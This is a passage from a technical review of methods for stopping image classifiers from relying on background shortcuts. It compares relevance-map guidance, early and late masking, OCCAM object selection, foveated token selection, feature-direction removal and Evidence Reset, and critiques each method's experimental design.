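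Two details of the design favour the guided networks. The researchers chose the weight of each term by its accuracy on random cues and then reported accuracy on the same test set, so part of a 1.6-point gain could come from picking the best of five weights. The test with the object alone also uses the same plain backgrounds as Sufficiency training, which gives that method an advantage because its networks have already seen such backgrounds. This second problem does not affect its gain on random cues, since those images have ordinary photographic backgrounds.

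Dembinsky and colleagues also checked the maps against the networks' responses. They removed 5% of the pixels at a time, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and recorded whether the prediction stayed the same. With $M_i$ and $L_i$ equal to 1 if it did after step $i$, and 0 otherwise, the fidelity score is

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

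The score is high if removing the "relevant" pixels changes the prediction early and removing the "irrelevant" ones does not. With 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1 and the tenth only 0.17.

Fidelity did not track either of the other measures. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the ResNet-18 more robust and more reliant on the object, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested. When corner squares matched the class equally often, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and the look of the maps, but fidelity fell again. The researchers suggest that training shifted the map towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

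High fidelity doesn't mean that a network avoids shortcuts either. If the network classifies images by the corner square, a faithful relevance map will highlight that square.

The improvement in the maps also carried over strongly to other explanations based on gradients, but less to occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the class score. Because occlusion changes the pixels, its results are harder to improve by changing the gradients alone. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise it directly.

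The paper gives its detailed results for the ResNet-18. It reports that the ViT-B/16 results support the same conclusions about accuracy, reliance and appearance, though the ViT started out stronger and had less room to improve. Fidelity rose more often in the ViT than in the ResNet-18, but no objective was consistently best.

### The defenders' reply

Ying, Hase and Bansal, whose VisFIS method is the source of the four objectives, argued in 2022 that an explanation's agreement with human annotations should predict accuracy only when the explanation is also faithful to the network. They found the largest OOD gains from combining the objectives. The combination did not consistently work best in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, but they reused the weights chosen for each objective separately instead of tuning them together, which may have limited its performance.

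The choice of target relevance map also matters. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching trained networks to locate the tips of cracks in material, and derived the target map from the physical stress field around the tip. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that guiding relevance can be useful when the target has a causal basis like this. An outline of a bird is a weaker target because it shows where the bird is but not which features identify it.

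The planted-shortcut results can't be applied directly to RobustViT or CFT, because the experiment used input gradients, which Elisha and colleagues consider unreliable for ViTs. Their view has some support, since RobustViT's map did much better than RRR's gradients on ImageNet-A. But training can also optimise a propagated map, and neither method's published tests show how much the prediction changes when only the background changes.

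A direct comparison could train three copies of the same ViT on the same 1,500 images: one with RobustViT's full loss, one with only the confidence term, and one with ordinary training after removing the backgrounds. If the full loss narrowed the background gap on ImageNet-9 more than the confidence term did, the relevance terms would have changed what the network relies on. If the third copy did as well as the first, the benefit would come from Chefer and colleagues' masks, and the relevance map would be unnecessary.

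## Can the background be removed from an already trained model's input or features?

An outline of the object makes it possible to delete the background without a relevance map, either from the image or from the network's features. Deleting it from the image usually works better if the method finds the right object.

### Masking before or after the network

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared the two options. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, $h$ the network and $g$ the classifier on top of it:

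$$\text{early masking: } y = g(h(x \odot m)), \qquad \text{late masking: } y = g(h(x) \odot m')$$

Here $m'$ is the mask shrunk to the feature grid. Early masking blacks out the background pixels, while late masking sets the features at background positions to zero.

The models were trained to name 200 bird species from the original CUB photographs and tested on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are new. Naming the species is much harder than telling waterbirds from landbirds, so these accuracies can't be compared with other Waterbirds results. A segmentation model trained on CUB's outlines supplied the masks.

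| Network | Masking in training and testing | Accuracy, frozen features | Accuracy, whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Late | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Early | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | None | 76.7% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B | Late | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B | Early | 86.9% | 88.8% |

Early masking worked best in every case. With frozen features, late masking helped the convolutional network almost as much but did not help the ViT. A plausible reason is that attention has already mixed the tokens by then, so zeroing the lake tokens leaves some information about the lake in the other tokens and may discard some about the bird.

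The ViT's classifier also used the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. When Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT whose classifier used only the average of the patch tokens, late masking raised accuracy from 67.7% to 84.5%. Early masking reached 89.2%. So late masking can work fairly well if the network trains with it and the classifier ignores the class token.

These results fit the idea that background information leaks through attention, but they don't test it directly. Late masking also gave much lower accuracy than early masking in the fine-tuned ConvNeXt, which has no attention, because convolutions spread information too. The smallest ConvNeXt reached 77.2% accuracy when the mask was applied after the last stage, 81.2% when it was applied one stage earlier and 88.0% when it was applied to the image. The two architectures also differed in pretraining and image size,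 so the table is not a fair comparison between them.

Masking the background only at test time shows whether removing it helps a model that is already trained. With frozen features and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, this raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 6.4 points for ViT-B and 2.6 points for ConvNeXt-B. Without any training on masked images, ViT-B got about three fifths of the benefit of early masking, and ConvNeXt-B got less than a fifth.

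### OCCAM: classify each object alone

The masks in that study came from a model trained to find birds. In most pictures, a method first has to decide which of several objects matters. Rubinstein and colleagues built a training-free method for this, called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks):

1. Outline every object in the image with a general segmentation model. Discard outlines that are tiny, broken into more than 30 pieces, or likely to be background because they cover most of the corners and edge midpoints.
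2. For each outline, paint everything outside it grey, crop the image to a square around the object and enlarge it.
3. Run each of these images through the encoder separately.
4. Score how likely each one is to show the main object, and keep the best.
5. Classify that image and ignore the rest.

They tried two scoring rules in step 4. One, which they also used on CounterAnimal, picks the image that gives the highest probability to the true label. The other needs no label. It averages the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, over $M = 5$ CLIP models and picks the image where the average is lowest:

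$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathcal{H}[p_k], \qquad \mathcal{H}[p] = -\sum_c p^c \log p^c$$

The table shows zero-shot results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The first two columns are worst-group accuracies, and the others are ordinary accuracies.

| Selection rule | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | ImageNet-D, backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
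| Lowest entropy | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| True label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

The last row is an upper bound that a user could not reach in practice. With two classes, the rule comes close to counting an image as correct if any of its segments looks like the right class. A classifier that guessed at random on each of five segments would then score about 97%.

Rubinstein and colleagues checked how much this matters on Waterbirds. The rule picked something other than the bird in only five of 100 randomly chosen images, and the correct outlines gave a worst-group accuracy of 96.7%. The 96.0% is therefore a fair estimate of what perfect selection would achieve there. They report no such check for UrbanCars. They also compare a SigLIP model's 78.5% on ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5's 73.3%, but only the SigLIP figure depends on the true label.

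Without the label, the gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.4 points to 3.2, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 falls below that of plain CLIP. The main difficulty is therefore now choosing among the outlines rather than finding them. Choosing by a single model's confidence did worse still, with 78.6% on Waterbirds. One possible reason is that a classifier whose only labels are bird names must assign one to every segment, and may do so with high confidence even when the segment is a branch.

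As with cropped ObjectNet photographs, the large gain on ImageNet-D may not come from removing the background alone.

AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP, keeps the whole image and takes the mask as a fourth input channel alongside the three colour channels. With selection by entropy, its accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 4.9, 4.0, 1.0 and 21.2 points in the order of the table. The gain on ImageNet-D is about half that from cropping, but accuracy does not fall on ImageNet-9. A wrong mask probably does less harm when the rest of the image is still visible.

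### Selecting patches by saliency or gaze

A ViT can also process only the patches that seem to matter. Ma, Zhao and colleagues applied this to medical images in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022). A separate model predicts which regions would attract a viewer's attention, and self-attention runs only among the patches in those regions. The last layer uses all patches to restore global information, so background cues can influence the prediction again. Li, Xue and Su (2025) instead use recorded sequences of human gaze, which requires an extra encoder.

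In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) have the network itself select the patches. Their model is inspired by the eye, which sees sharply only in a small central area, the fovea. In each block, convolutions combine every token with its neighbours at three scales, and a linear layer then selects which tokens to process. The others pass on unchanged and can be selected in a later block. An extra loss term keeps the share of selected tokens near a target.

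To test for shortcuts, they colour-tinted each training image according to its class and measured accuracy on untinted images. The table compares their model with DeiT-S, an ordinary ViT of the same size, on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Target share of tokens | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after tinted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | All | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| Foveated | 20% | 75.4% | 44.8% |
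| Foveated | 50% | 81.9% | 56.5% |
| Foveated | 80% | 84.0% | 61.1% |
| Foveated | 100% | 84.5% | 62.4% |

The foveated model became more robust to the tint as it kept more patches. If dropping patches removed the shortcut, we would expect the reverse. The tint covers the whole image, so every patch contains it. The improvement over DeiT-S more likely comes from the convolutions, since the foveated model did best when it processed every token. Akkaya and colleagues did not test misleading backgrounds, and their model has to be trained from scratch.

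Robots provide a more direct test. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce a mask marking the robot and the objects that matter for its task. While fine-tuning a robot policy (the model that turns camera images and instructions into movements), they penalised the difference between the policy's average attention and the mask. The finished policy runs without the mask.

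Sun and colleagues then placed three to five unrelated objects at random on the simulated table. On the Coffee task, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 90% of ordinary scenes but only 58% of cluttered ones. With guided attention, it succeeded in 92% and 85%, and its attention overlapped much more with the relevant regions. These results show that guiding attention can change a policy's behaviour as well as its attention maps. However, clutter on a table is a different problem from misleading backgrounds, and the guidance requires fine-tuning.

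### Removing heads and directions

Other methods edit the network's features instead of the image. Every layer of a ViT adds its output to the class token, so the final class token is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each attention head. In 2023, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this to describe the heads of CLIP models in words. Some heads mostly represented locations, and replacing their contributions with averages improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without retraining.

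The method works best if the heads that encode scenery encode nothing else. If a head contributes information about both lakes and ducks, removing its contribution discards both. Removing a head's direct contribution also leaves in place whatever later layers computed from its output.

One can also remove a single direction from the final vector $h$. If $v$ is the "water" direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

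$$\bar h = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

Afterwards, $v^\top \bar h = 0$, so a linear classifier can no longer use that direction. The projection can also weaken features whose directions overlap with $v$, even in images without water. Suppose the "duck" direction $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $v$, and an image shows a duck without any water, so that $h = 5d$. Then $v^\top h = 3$, and the projection lowers the duck signal from 5 to $5 - 3 \times 0.6 = 3.2$, a loss of just over a third.

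In SwordBench, Zaigrajew and colleagues measure this loss as collateral damage. With $\psi$ as the classifier on top of the encoder, it is the drop in accuracy on images that lack the unwanted concept:

$$\text{CD} = \text{Acc}(\psi(h)) - \text{Acc}(\psi(\bar h))$$

The damage depends strongly on how one finds $v$. One method fits a linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), to separate images with the concept from those without it. Another takes the difference between the average vectors of the two sets. For DINOv2 features of celebrity faces, the SVM direction caused average damage of 0.02 points and the difference of means 15.3 points. On skin lesions, the figures were 1.6 and 9.0. The two methods differed much less in how well they detected the concepts.

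A direction that detects a cue well may also fail to remove its effect. Using pairs of images, one with an added cue and one without, Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy lost to the cue was still missing after the projection, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). With SigLIP features and one watermark, this share was 0.39 for the SVM direction and 0.04 for a direction computed from the differences within pairs, although the second direction detected the watermark much less well. For blurred images, the SVM direction detected the blur perfectly, but projecting that direction out recovered no accuracy.

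A classifier can separate two sets using one reliable sign of the cue, even if the cue also changes the vector in many other ways. This may also be true of scenery, but these tests don't show whether it is. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider Waterbirds a poor dataset for this purpose because its two backgrounds lie in opposite directions, and they leave it out of their main results.

### Building a vector without a background

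Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, propose that in CLIP and SigLIP 2, the vector of a scene is roughly the sum of an object vector and a background vector. To test this, they pasted 300,000 objects onto random scenes and computed the cosine similarity between the vector of each composite and the sum of the vectors of its two parts. For ViT-B/16, the average similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

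These values are less impressive than they look because CLIP vectors all lie in a narrow cone, as Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. If every pair of vectors had a similarity of 0.5, a composite would score 0.58 against the sum of two images unrelated to it.

Their method needs only an approximate sum. It pastes one object onto $K$ random backgrounds and averages the vectors of the results:

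$$a \approx v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the same average background for every object, so it no longer helps tell classes apart. The researchers then retrain the encoder to map the object to $a$ (scaled to length one) regardless of the background. Retraining goes further than editing a finished model, but one retrained encoder can serve several tasks.

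They trained linear classifiers on the encoders' features, using the Waterbirds variant in which every training background matches the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Encoder | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Retrained on the same composites with class labels | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Retrained with averaged vectors | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The middle row shows that most of the improvement comes from training the encoder on the composites, and that the averaged vectors add 16 to 20 points. The classifier's training data had no birds on the wrong background, but the encoder had already been trained on birds on random backgrounds. Those composites were also made from CUB and Places, the sources of Waterbirds. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can avoid the shortcut without counterexamples.

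Another experiment by Zaazou and Thomas shows that high accuracy on composite images of pasted birds may not carry over to real photographs. When they replaced the averaged vectors with two arbitrary ones, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on composites but only 11.7% on real photographs. The full method did transfer to real photographs, raising worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders on two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal.

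### When a cue outlives its tokens

Late masking and token deletion assume that a cue still sits where it entered the image. Wang and Lu, whose token swaps on Waterbirds stopped working a little over halfway through a ViT, measured when this assumption fails. Let $z$ be the score of the predicted class for the original image, $z_{\text{free}}$ the score when the cue is absent from the input, and $z_\ell$ the score when only the cue's own tokens are replaced at layer $\ell$. They define withdrawability as

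$$W_\ell = \frac{z - z_\ell}{z - z_{\text{free}}}$$

Suppose the "waterbird" score is 5 with a lake and 2 without it. If replacing the lake tokens at an early layer gives 2.3, the replacement removes 90% of the lake's effect, so $W_\ell$ is 0.9. If replacing them at a late layer gives 4.7, $W_\ell$ is 0.1. Wang and Lu say the evidence is "locked in" once $W_\ell$ drops to a low value and stays there.

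In the ViT, the difference between the two runs usually began to spread beyond the background tokens before the swap stopped working, so a correction is still possible in the layers between those two points. In 91% of the Waterbirds images, the best layer for a correction came before lock-in. Choosing such a layer instead of a later one raised worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points.

The classifiers in the paper's title keep using cues after "removal", which here means replacing the cue's tokens inside the network. If the lake is missing from the input image, the classifier has no lake cue to keep using. Lock-in is a problem for methods that erase tokens at particular positions. Projecting a direction out of the final vector could still remove a cue that arrived through other tokens, as long as one direction captures its effect.

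The proposed remedy, Evidence Reset, trains one small network to predict the best layer for each image and another to fill in what the tokens would have contained without the cue. The original classifier stays fixed. The table gives averages over a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. "Usual cues" means the cues match the label.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, usual cues | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, usual cues |
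|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| DFR | 89.8% | 97.0% | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Cue removed from the input | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

Evidence Reset has the highest worst-group accuracy, but it needs a mask of the cue for every new image, and it trains on pairs of images with and without the cue. Of the other methods in the table, only the fixed-layer reset has such pairs for training.

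Wang and Lu compare removing a cue from the input with resetting it inside the network (Evidence Reset). On Waterbirds, input removal left a residual of 0.36, where 0 is a perfect match to their target, and Evidence Reset left 0.14. They conclude that the two interventions are not equivalent. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the target is the prediction for an image without the cue, so a perfect edit of the input would match it exactly. The residual from input removal must therefore come from differences between the edited test image and the cue-free reference, and a better edit might close much of the gap.

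### What accuracy does removal cost?

Removing the cue from the input also lowered accuracy on images where the cue matched the correct class, by 5 points on Waterbirds and almost 8 on UrbanCars. Some of this loss may come from flawed edits, but some is unavoidable because the cue was useful evidence in those images.

Removing the background lowers accuracy more for some networks than for others. When Aniraj and colleagues masked the backgrounds in the ordinary CUB test set of bird photographs, without retraining the networks on masked images, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 77.5%, while ViT-B's fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%. When the ViT was also trained on masked images, it reached 90.1%, slightly higher than without masks.

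Removing the background should reduce accuracy most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background raises the odds of a waterbird from 0.30 to 5.7. If the bird is sharp and its pixels favour "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, the odds become 5.7 / 1,000, and the probability of a waterbird is below 1%. If the bird is blurred and its pixels favour "landbird" by only 2 to 1, the odds become 5.7 / 2, and the probability is 74%, compared with 13% without the background.

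A classifier that ignores the water would therefore get most such blurred birds wrong as long as the usual pairings hold. When the pairings break, the water is most misleading for these same birds. None of these studies reports accuracy separately for small, blurred or hidden objects, so the size of this loss in accuracy is unknown. Testing the same images with and without masks, grouped by the object's size and visibility, would measure it.

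Removing the background from only some images can limit the loss of accuracy. Evidence Reset can leave an image unedited, and Wang and Lu tested it without that option. Averaged over both datasets and both networks, accuracy on images with the usual cues fell from 96.9% to 95.3%, while worst-group accuracy changed by half a percentage point.
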